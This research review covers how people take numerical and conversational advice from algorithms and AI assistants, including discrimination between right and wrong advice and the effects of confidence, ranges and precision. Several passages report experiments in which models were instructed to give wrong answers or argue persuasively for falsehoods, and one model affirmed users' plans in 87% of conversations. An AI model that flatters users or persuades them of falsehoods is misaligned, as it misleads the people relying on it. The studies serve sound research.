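Early research produced apparently conflicting findings on whether people discount a machine's advice more than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it, even over a less accurate human. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the control conditions chose the algorithm's forecast more often than a human's, although people soon began using the phrase "algorithm aversion" to mean a general distrust of algorithms.

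Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the correct answer. Those told that the estimate came from an algorithm moved an average of 45% of the way towards it from their first guess, and those told that it was the average of other people's estimates moved 30%. Logg and colleagues called this "algorithm appreciation" and also found it for forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

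Because the advice was the same under both labels, its quality can't explain the difference. The averages don't show what people did differently, so Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the data with their two-step model. The algorithm label affected the initial choice, making people more likely to adopt the advice outright, but it did not explain how far people moved once they had decided to compromise. This is less reassuring than if people had carefully given the advice more weight, since someone who adopts an answer outright also adopts its errors.

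More recent work points towards algorithm appreciation for numerical questions. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to reduce algorithm aversion, but their participants didn't show any. Two preregistered experiments showed participants that the algorithm was good but imperfect, which should produce aversion. People still discounted the advice less when they thought it came from an algorithm. They gave advice from an algorithm and a human together no more weight than advice from an algorithm alone.

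By contrast, the evidence on decisions that affect people personally suggests a preference for human advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to accept it, but there was no significant difference when they were only evaluating what a human or an AI had written. The preference for humans was also weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. This could reconcile the two sets of results, because guessing a stranger's weight has little personal relevance for most people. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) likewise cites earlier research that found more aversion on subjective tasks, though Logg and colleagues found appreciation on a highly subjective task involving romantic attraction.

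People may respond more to information about an adviser's accuracy than to the kind of adviser. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, compared algorithms, human experts and systems that combined the two. People expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but didn't use their advice more. When the researchers stated how accurate each source was, people relied more on the more accurate ones, whatever their type. Studies that compare "AI" with "human" advice without stating accuracy may therefore mostly measure participants' assumptions about accuracy.

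All these experiments measure how people respond once they have the advice, but in everyday life people have to decide to ask for it. In a later part of Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, participants could see the personal AI's forecast only if they typed a code in time. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and in 20% with a ten-character code and a shorter time limit. Some of the fall came from failed attempts, and 20 of the 69 participants did not see the forecast in any of those ten rounds. A study that shows everyone the advice measures only how much weight people give it, but an assistant's influence also depends on how often they consult it.

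### When the advice is a conversation

Researchers can ask the sister to choose between lending £6,000, lending £2,000 and refusing, both before and after she talks to the assistant. This works even though "Should I lend him the money?" doesn't have a numerical answer and the conversation may last ten minutes. The switching rate is the share of people who switch to the option the assistant recommended. It should exclude people who had already chosen that option, because they can't switch to it.

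People also change their minds without advice, especially about a hard decision they have just had to think about. Suppose that 30 of 100 people who planned to lend the full amount switch to £2,000 after talking to the assistant. If 12 of another 100 do the same after thinking it over alone, the advice accounts for about 18 of the 30. The comparison group has to answer twice, with the same delay in between, so that researchers can measure how much people change their minds on their own.

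When the decision is weeks away, a researcher can ask what the person intends to do. This is quick, but people may say they intend to follow the advice just to please the researcher, or may have planned to do the same thing before they got it. If 70% of people intend to put the loan in writing after the assistant suggests it, and 60% of those who never saw the suggestion also intend to, the effect is only 10 percentage points.

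Researchers can also ask people later whether they followed the advice. This gets closer to real behaviour, but it relies on memory and on each person's idea of what counts as following. Someone told to talk to her partner, check her budget and lend £2,000 might say yes after doing only the first. The UK trial's 75% figure for following the advice does not alone show how many people would have done the same thing anyway, so such trials need a comparison group. People in that group never received the advice, so researchers have to ask everyone about the actions themselves, such as whether they lent money and how much.

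Self-reports and decisions can disagree about which adviser had more influence, even within one experiment. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* includes an experiment about splitting £97 with a charity. Participants rated the AI's advice more convincing than human advice (an average of 5.0 against 3.5) and reported that it had changed their minds slightly more. But the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

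The AI may still have influenced people despite that result. The figures are compatible with an average anywhere from about £10 below the no-advice group's to about £1 above it. Averages can also hide movement in opposite directions, because a £20 increase by one person cancels a £20 cut by another. The participants who got advice had stated a provisional split before the conversation, so the researchers could see how far each of them moved. But the no-advice group decided only once, so the researchers couldn't use it to tell how much of that movement would have happened without advice.

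Researchers can also look for uptake in people's own words. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma with a language model and wrote advice about it. Any two texts about the same dilemma will share some language, so the researchers compared each participant's advice with the model's messages to that participant and, as a baseline, with its messages to someone else about the same dilemma. The advice was more similar to the messages the participant had read. Some of that similarity could still have come from the participant, since a model also picks up the wording and opinions of the person it is talking to.

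The donation experiment shows how far a model can move towards the user. When the researchers asked the AI directly how to split the £97, it gave everything to the charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers.

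This undermines every measure of uptake that uses the advice as its target. If the sister says that she wants to lend £6,000 and the assistant agrees, the weight of advice is undefined, there is no switch to count, and she can truthfully report that she did what it recommended. The assistant may have made her more confident in a bad plan, but she would still appear to have followed its advice. A researcher can avoid this problem by first asking the assistant about the same case without mentioning her preference. If it then recommends £2,000, the researcher can use that figure to measure both how far she moved towards the assistant's view and how far the assistant moved towards hers.

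## Testing whether people follow good advice more than bad

Measuring exactly how far the sister moved towards the assistant's view doesn't show whether she was right to move, because uptake includes acceptance of good and bad recommendations alike. A developer could raise uptake by making the assistant more accurate, or by making it more persuasive but no more accurate, and no one could distinguish the two from the uptake figure alone.

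To test whether people follow good advice more than bad, a researcher needs advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and a way to tell which is which. Suppose that assistants A and B each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about personal loans, such as whether a contract allows early repayment without a fee, and each gets 70 right. People who use A follow its advice 90% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. For people who use B, the figures are 80% and 30%.

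| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 63 of 70 | 56 of 70 |
| Wrong answers followed | 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Total uptake | 87 | 65 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 6 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Discrimination | 10 points | 50 points |
| Correct decisions | 69 | 77 |

Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves the right one, so A's users make 63 + 6 = 69 correct decisions and B's make 56 + 21 = 77. B's users do better even though they follow its advice less often and both assistants give equally good advice. The difference comes from discrimination, which is the rate of following correct advice minus the rate of following incorrect advice.

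*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz, 2026) uses "appropriate reliance" to mean reliance that changes with the quality of the recommendation. Overreliance is accepting faulty advice despite evidence against it, and underreliance is rejecting useful advice without a good reason. The same person can do both. Assistant A's users accept 24 wrong answers and reject 7 right ones.

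Mizrak and colleagues built a test of whether people follow good AI advice more than bad, using 24 workplace scenarios, and gave it to 780 employees in Türkiye. Scores correlated moderately (0.41) with a separate measure of the quality of people's decisions at work. They generally correlated less with what people reported about their own dealings with AI, so a questionnaire about trust or AI literacy is a poor substitute for watching people handle good and bad advice.

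### Three comparisons for the final decision

High discrimination doesn't guarantee the most correct decisions. If both assistants improved until they were right on 95 questions and their users kept the same habits, A's users would make 86.5 correct decisions on average and B's only 79.5, because B's users would reject 19 right answers while avoiding 3.5 wrong ones. The habits of A's users lead to more correct decisions once the assistants are right more than about 83% of the time. Researchers therefore also have to report final accuracy and compare it with a baseline.

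Researchers usually compare people who have an assistant's help with people working alone. Suppose the same people would get 60 questions right without help. A's users have gained 9 correct decisions, so a developer could truthfully announce that the assistant improves people's decisions. But the assistant alone gets 70 right, so A's users would have done slightly better by copying every answer. B's users got more right than they would have alone, and more than the assistant did.

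The remaining comparison is with the best score anyone could get by combining the person's answers with the assistant's. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 12 of the 100 questions (40% of the 30 the assistant gets wrong), so someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 88 right. Nobody knows that, and someone with no clue about which answers to doubt can do no better than copy the assistant and get 70. The best achievable score is between 70 and 88, depending on how well the available clues, such as each party's confidence, indicate who is right.

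The rates of following also need a baseline. People who are right on 60% of the questions and never see the advice will still agree with 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and this 20-point gap looks like an ability to tell good advice from bad. As with the switching rate, researchers can correct for this by recording people's first answers and looking only at disagreements. In this example, the person and the assistant disagree 46 times. The assistant is right in 28 of these cases and the person in 18, so a good user switches in most of the 28 and keeps their first answer in most of the 18.

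### Underusing the better adviser

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, calculated the best achievable result for each decision. Their 89 participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, some of them drifting in the same direction. Participants marked that direction on a circle and rated how likely they were to be within 10 degrees of the true direction. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction. Better accuracy earned them more money.

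Each participant worked with seven advisers in turn, making 54 decisions with each. The researchers built the advisers from the participant's earlier performance. One was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and one was 20 points less accurate. Two others differed from the participant only in average confidence, one being more confident and the other less. Two more had the participant's accuracy and average confidence, but one was confident mainly when it was right, while the other's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. The last matched the participant in every respect.

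For the benchmark, the researchers wrote a Bayesian model, a program that starts with no assumptions about either party and updates by the rules of probability. It used only what the participant could see at that moment (both answers, both confidence ratings and the results so far) to calculate the most probable direction. A participant who did worse than the model had therefore failed to use information on the screen.

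People adapted to their advisers but made too little use of the good ones. In the first experiment, with 46 people, advice raised average accuracy from 42% to 51%. Participants gave more weight to more accurate advisers, and the inaccurate one did not lower their accuracy. They gained 16 points with the more accurate adviser, but still finished 6 points below what that adviser achieved alone and 12 below the benchmark model. With the adviser whose confidence was informative, they fell 8 points short of the model. They did about as well as the model with the less accurate adviser and with the one whose confidence was meaningless.

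Failing to notice which advisers were good doesn't seem to explain much of the problem. In the second experiment, the researchers told the other 43 people, before each set of decisions, how accurate and confident both they and the adviser were. This barely helped. The shortfall with the more accurate adviser was still 10 points, and the average weight on advice was 0.35, compared with 0.36 before. It should have been about 0.5, since the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants.

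Zonca and colleagues blame two errors. One is egocentric discounting, which here extended to confidence. People responded more to changes in their own confidence than to changes in the adviser's. The other is failing to apply general knowledge to a particular case. The sister might know that the assistant reads loan contracts better than she does and still prefer her own reading of this one.

Results varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. The one-third of participants whose use of advice was furthest from the model gained 0 to 2 points from most advisers and lost 4 points with the inaccurate one. The one-third closest to the model gained 13 points on average, and 7 points even with the inaccurate adviser. That adviser was right often enough to help people who could tell when its answers were correct.

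### Accepting wrong answers from a chatbot

Experiments with chatbots usually report the opposite problem. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles of a kind that tempts most readers into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the reader has to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the correct answer is five cents.

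In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation for each answer. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time when the advice was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, so their discrimination was 13 percentage points.

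People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), and more wrong answers among the seven did not significantly reduce that confidence.

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to describe this pattern of adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. People followed four in every five wrong answers, but that figure overstates the damage because many of them would have given the planted answer anyway. A rough correction assumes that the chatbot had no effect on people who didn't consult it, and that those who did would otherwise have solved 45.8% of the puzzles like everyone else. On those assumptions, wrong advice cut their success rate to about 19%. They therefore lost about 27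 right answers per 100 consultations, which is serious but much less than the 80 per 100 that the uncorrected figure suggests.

The main measures also don't fully justify the word "surrender". Someone who reads the chatbot's explanation, thinks it over and finds it convincing gives the same answer as someone who copies it without reading. The experiment shows that people often accepted wrong answers, but it doesn't show how much they thought before accepting them.

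A chatbot that is wrong half the time scores 50% alone. People with access to it averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for those working without it. Someone who always knew whether to trust the chatbot or their own answer would have scored about 73%. Access to even this unreliable chatbot therefore helped slightly on average, but people gained only about 5 of a possible 27 percentage points.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants a 30-second limit. Time pressure lowered overall accuracy but had no reliable effect on how well people told right advice from wrong. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed right advice slightly more often.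 Discrimination between right and wrong advice rose from about 8 points to 34.5.

That is a large improvement, but payment and feedback also made people much better at solving the puzzles by themselves. On the one puzzle each participant had to solve without the chatbot, success rose from 42.4% to 64.2%. With the chatbot available, the paid group solved 63.3% overall, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time no longer helped them. On the puzzles where it was wrong, they solved only 45.5%.

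### Saying "I don't know"

Someone who isn't sure can also decline to answer, which is often the wisest thing to do. Shaw and Nave didn't measure this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, in which it was the main outcome. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could leave any question blank or say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so that a language model trained on text would probably make something up. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

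In the first experiment, participants could ask the live model each question. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the later experiments used its recorded answers. In the second, third and fourth experiments, people could choose whether to see the advice, and in the fifth it appeared automatically. From the third experiment on, some participants had money at stake. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions people declined to answer and the share they got right.

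| Experiment | People | Declined, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: live model | 314 | 36% → 6% | – |
| 2: recorded answers | 310 | 44% → 3% | – |
| 3: no money at stake | 812 in all | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 3: money at stake | | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 4: no money at stake | 843 in all | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 4: money at stake | | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
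| 5: no money at stake | 853 in all | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 5: money at stake | | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

People rated their confidence only in the third experiment. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to the advice raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake. Asking for a confidence rating may have encouraged people to guess, which would explain why fewer of them declined to answer in that experiment even without AI. The fourth experiment omitted the rating and included a reminder of the payment rule before every question.

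Payment had a modest effect. With AI available, it raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points, and people asked for advice slightly less often in the third experiment (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4) and the fourth (4.5 instead of 5.3). It did not significantly increase "I don't know" answers in the third experiment, but it raised them by about 6 percentage points in the next two when AI was available. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but the effect was similarly small with and without AI.

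In the fourth experiment, people playing for money lost nothing on questions they left blank. Those without AI got about 27% right and 32% wrong, which works out to an average loss of 3 cents over six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, an average loss of 36 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. That doesn't quite follow, because nobody had told the participants that it was wrong. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right about films four times in five can reasonably take its answer instead of declining to answer, and feel more confident, even if that expectation is false. The fall in correct answers is stronger evidence of a problem, because it means that some people gave a wrong answer when they would otherwise have answered correctly, not just when they didn't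 know.

### Whether a bad record puts people off

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people correct false beliefs about an assistant by noticing its mistakes. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer. On the first four questions, that answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often it persuaded them.

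| Experiment and type of advice | Told the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation with AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: conversation with AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation with AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: conversation with AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint from AI | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
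| 3: one-line hint from AI | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: conversation with AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: conversation with a person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant with a good record far more than one with a bad record. When they didn't learn the answers, the record made no significant difference, even on the fifth question, when one assistant had been right all four times and the other wrong all four times. The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, took place at different times, but a third randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback and had the same result.

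The first two experiments ended with a question on which the participant was very unsure, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. The third was a harder test because it ended with the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Across all conditions, the assistant still talked 42% of people out of the right answer in conversation.

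Trust seems to start high and fall as people see evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers in 83% of first disagreements, before the advisers had a track record, and human advisers in 50%. Participants were not told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly.

These results show that people can learn which assistant is more reliable without learning to tell its good answers from its bad ones. In the third experiment, people who received feedback had reasonably learned to rely on the assistant that had been right four times. Its record showed how often it was right, but not whether its fifth answer was right. That answer misled 67% of them, compared with 21% for the assistant they had learned to distrust.

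The evidence on whether people can tell true claims from false ones is mixed. On the final question of the first experiment, the AI persuaded people 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could be due to chance. But people did better on questions where they began with a confident opinion. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, among people without feedback, true answers won 81% of disagreements and false ones 48%. With one-line hints, the figures were 25% and 32%, so true answers had no such advantage. Conversation made people better at telling true from false, but it also made them accept more falsehoods.

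In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones, while the AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The success rate fell more for humans than for the AI when the claims were false, but this difference was not statistically significant. People may find it easier to tell when a human is defending a false answer.

The experiments gave feedback within seconds, but people rarely get it that quickly in real life. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult assistants about things they don't already know, which makes it hard for them to spot errors. Feedback on financial or career advice may take months and depend on many other causes, and feedback on personal matters may never come. If her brother stops paying in month seven, the sister can't tell whether the assistant misjudged him or his van broke down. Over a year she might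 ask for advice on fifty such matters and find out clearly whether it was good for two or three of them.

### Why people underuse some advice and overuse other advice

Part of the conflict comes from what each experiment could detect. Suppose a man follows 60% of the advice he gets, whether it is good or bad. If the adviser is always right, he ignores 40% of good advice and the researchers report underuse. If the adviser is always wrong, he follows 60% of bad advice and they report overuse, even though he has behaved the same way. Marcoccia and colleagues could find almost nothing but overreliance, because there was hardly any good advice to reject. Zonca and colleagues gave people advisers that were on average as good as they were, so participants could make either error, and found mainly underuse.

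Chatbot users also underuse good answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people failed to solve 29% of the puzzles for which the chatbot had the right answer ready, mostly because they never asked it. The rate of following doesn't include these failures to ask, because it is calculated only from the people who asked.

Some of the difference is real, though, and the tasks probably explain part of it. People who estimate the direction of moving dots have seen the dots and just committed to an answer, whereas someone who can't remember a cartoon turtle has no evidence of their own to weigh against the chatbot's answer. Jones and colleagues found the same tendency in their experiments, where people held out more often when they had been more confident. Committing to a first answer doesn't fully protect people, since all of their participants had done so and many still gave way.

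Numerical estimates also allow compromise. A person can move their estimate a third of the way towards an adviser's, which usually helps when the two estimates are equally good. People can't compromise this way when they choose between categories such as "cat" and "dog", so doubts that would lead to a smaller shift in a numerical experiment have to end in full acceptance or full rejection of the advice.

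Feedback probably matters more than payment. Zonca's participants learned the truth after every decision and saw that their advisers were wrong more than half the time. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people for accuracy without telling them after each question whether they had been right, and reliance on the AI fell only a little. Jones and colleagues gave feedback without paying for correct answers, and this greatly affected whether people kept trusting a bad assistant. Shaw and Nave changed both at once, so their third experiment can't separate the effects of feedback and payment. The comparison across experiments is only suggestive, because they also used different questions and participants.

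The clearest evidence concerns the medium, because Jones and colleagues varied it while keeping the questions the same. A one-line hint giving the answer, labelled as coming from an AI assistant, persuaded 17% of people on the final question, while a conversation persuaded 42%. Zonca's advisers offered only a line on a circle and a confidence rating, which is much closer to the hint than to a conversation. Explanations may account for much of the conversation's advantage, but a conversation also lets the assistant answer objections and keeps people thinking about its side of the question for longer.

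No single experiment has varied all of these features together, so we can't use the weight of 0.36 from a laboratory task to predict that people will be too cautious with a chatbot, or the 80% from Shaw and Nave to predict that they will accept that share of its errors about their mortgage.

### What planted errors leave out

Researchers who plant wrong advice choose how often it is wrong, so the error rates in Shaw and Nave's experiments (50%) and Marcoccia's (nearly 100%) can't be used to estimate how often assistants are wrong in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues make the same point. In July 2026, they put the six film questions to three more capable models, and all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

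An assistant's error rate helps determine whether people more often accept wrong answers or reject right ones. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed the chatbot 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, if half the answers were wrong, people would accept 40 wrong answers and reject about 4 right ones in 100 consultations. If only 2% were wrong, they would accept fewer than 2 wrong answers and reject about 7 right ones, so trusting the assistant too little would be the more common mistake. One accepted error could still do more harm than seven rejected right answers if it concerns a drug dose or the rent.

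Those rates may also change. People who rarely catch an assistant making mistakes may stop looking for them, and Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the advice is usually right. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Shaw and Nave used the most tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, and Jones's assistants were told to persuade. An ordinary assistant that misreads a loan contract has no such instruction. It might admit the mistake at the first objection, or it might agree with a user whose objection is wrong.

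A better estimate needs two measurements. The researcher first measures how often the assistant is wrong by collecting real questions, letting it answer them as it normally would, and having experts mark the answers. The researcher then shows a selection of those answers to people who don't know the marks, and measures separately how often they follow right and wrong ones. The selection includes extra wrong answers because, if 5% of the original answers were wrong, a random sample of 200 would contain only about ten. The results are then weighted by the original proportions. With that 5% error rate, if people follow 60% of the wrong answers, about 3 in every 100 consultations end with someone accepting an error.

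This works for the sister's questions about interest and repayment, but not yet for "Am I selfish if I refuse?", because the experts would first have to agree on which answers to mark as wrong.

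## How confidence, specificity and explanation change uptake

An assistant that has read a loan contract for the sister could tell her "You can repay early without a fee", or "I'm certain you can repay early without a fee", or the same thing followed by a paragraph about clause 9. All three answers make the same claim about the contract, so they are all correct or all wrong. If she is more likely to follow one than another, the wording has changed uptake without improving the recommendation.

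### The same advice in different words

To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher writes a right answer and a wrong answer to each question, then rewrites both in every style. For example, forty questions about loan contracts, with two answers each in four styles, make 320 texts. Each participant sees every question once, in a version that a computer picks at random, and decides what to do. Because the choice is random, easier questions or more trusting participants can't explain a difference between the styles.

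For each style, the researcher then reports how many percentage points it adds to the rate at which people follow right advice (*a*) and wrong advice (*b*). A style that adds 10 points to both has only made people more compliant. A style improves discrimination if *a* is larger than *b*, and ideally *b* would be negative.

Final accuracy can hide this. If the assistant is right a share *p* of the time on two-option questions, the style changes the share of correct decisions by

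*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Suppose a style makes people 10 points more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice. If the assistant is right 75% of the time, the style raises correct decisions by 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points. If the assistant is right 40% of the time, it lowers them by 2 points. In neither case do people get better at spotting errors.

"I'm certain" is itself a claim, and if an assistant says it only when it is nearly always right, people are sensible to follow its advice more when it does. The experiment deliberately attaches "I'm certain" to right and wrong answers equally often, so it measures how badly an assistant that sounded certain about everything could mislead people. It doesn't show that people are foolish to listen to confident advisers in general.

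### Confident advisers and visible mistakes

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one. The advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought they were and, in the last experiment, how many of their forecasts the students thought had been right. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic: people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

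People might stop relying on the heuristic after an adviser makes an obvious mistake. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this by varying confidence and accuracy separately. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, then gave a ten-pound range and a level of confidence. The adviser was about 95% confident for some participants and about 30% confident for others. Advisers of each type were either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all five, and participants learned the true weight each time.

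Confidence made accurate advisers more credible and inaccurate ones less credible. On a five-point scale of credibility, accurate advisers scored 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they were hesitant, while inaccurate advisers scored 2.23 if they were confident and 2.84 if they were hesitant. But the advisers' earlier confidence made no significant difference to their influence on five further photographs, where people gave an average weight of 0.84 to advisers who had been right and 0.54 to those who had been wrong.

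In a second study, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser was. Some learned this for free after each photograph, some had to give up one of the lottery tickets they earned for accuracy to learn it, and some never found out. The table gives the average weight of advice.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
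|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the other two differences are statistically significant. Without feedback, people gave right and wrong advisers almost the same weight (0.77 and 0.79), so a confident adviser who was always wrong kept their influence.

Confidence also discouraged people from checking the advice. When feedback cost a ticket, people randomly assigned a hesitant adviser bought it 1.58 times out of five on average, compared with 0.63 times for those assigned a confident one. People who never bought feedback gave confident advisers twice as much weight as hesitant ones (0.83 and 0.42), while those who bought some weighted the two equally. But people chose whether to buy feedback, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

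Most people who ask an AI assistant for personal advice are closer to the bottom row than the top one, because they rarely get quick feedback.

### Hesitant advisers and uncertain forecasts

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found that whether people penalise advisers for being uncertain depends on how the advisers express it. In 11 studies with 4,806 people, participants forecast an uncertain event after getting advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They judged confident advisers more favourably than advisers who were "not sure". But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between advisers, they were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. The one exception,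 according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked hearing "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

Those studies measured what people thought of the advice and the adviser. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured uptake in 12 further studies with 17,615 people, most of whom predicted the results of sports games for money. Participants made their own prediction and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser. For roughly half of them, the guess came with a confidence interval, for example a best guess of 45 points with a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's.

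The interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's guess. Uptake rose in 11 of the 12 studies, although the increase was too small to be statistically significant in several of them. The effect didn't depend on the width of the interval, whether people had seen the adviser's past results, or whether the advice was good or random. Like the other features here, an interval therefore slightly raises uptake but doesn't help people tell good advice from bad.

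Much of the conflict with Sah's results disappears if we separate an adviser's doubt about the event from their doubt about themselves. An adviser who says "It could be anywhere from 30 to 60 points" sounds as if they know the sport, while one who says "I'm not sure" does not. The hesitant advisers in Sah's experiments gave a low number for a narrow claim, such as 30% confidence that a man weighs between 150 and 159 pounds. If that adviser's doubt follows a bell curve centred on the band, they could express the same belief as 75% confidence that he weighs between 140 and 169 pounds. Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest that people would respond better to the second version, although none of these studies compared two wordings of one belief.

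Price and Stone's finding is harder to reconcile with the 2018 studies, because both of their advisers gave probabilities and students still preferred the more extreme one. This may be because Price and Stone compared a moderate forecast with a more extreme one, while the 2018 studies compared uncertain advice with advice that claimed certainty. Sports fans know that nobody can be certain of a score, so they may take an extreme probability as a sign of expertise but a claim of certainty as a sign of ignorance.

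An assistant can state its uncertainty honestly without losing the sister's attention. "He'll probably take about 60 weeks, and most likely between 45 and 80" should get at least as much uptake as a bare "60 weeks", and more than "I'm not sure, maybe 60 weeks". Because a dishonest assistant could just as easily make up a range, an evaluator also has to score whether the ranges contain the truth as often as the stated confidence implies.

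### Exact figures and concrete steps

More exact numbers also raise uptake. Schultze and Loschelder (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, tested 195 people to see whether they would follow advice more as it became more precise, or whether extremely precise advice would backfire, perhaps because it looks absurd. The results supported the first prediction, although uptake didn't rise with every increase in precision. An assistant that says "61.3 weeks" may therefore sway the sister more than one that says "about 60", even if it has no better evidence.

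Schultze and Loschelder also found that perceived quality statistically mediated the effect. People rated more precise advice as better, people who rated advice as better followed it more, and these ratings statistically accounted for at least part of the link between precision and uptake. This fits the idea that people treat precision as a sign of quality, but Schultze and Loschelder point out that it isn't proof, because they varied the precision of the advice but not its perceived quality. People might, for example, decide to follow the advice first and then rate it highly to match.

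A precise number and a range can both raise uptake. These findings are compatible because Gaertig and Simmons added the range to a best guess without changing the guess, so their participants lost no precision and gained some information. An assistant that replaced "60 weeks" with "somewhere between 45 and 80" would remove the best guess, and might well reduce uptake.

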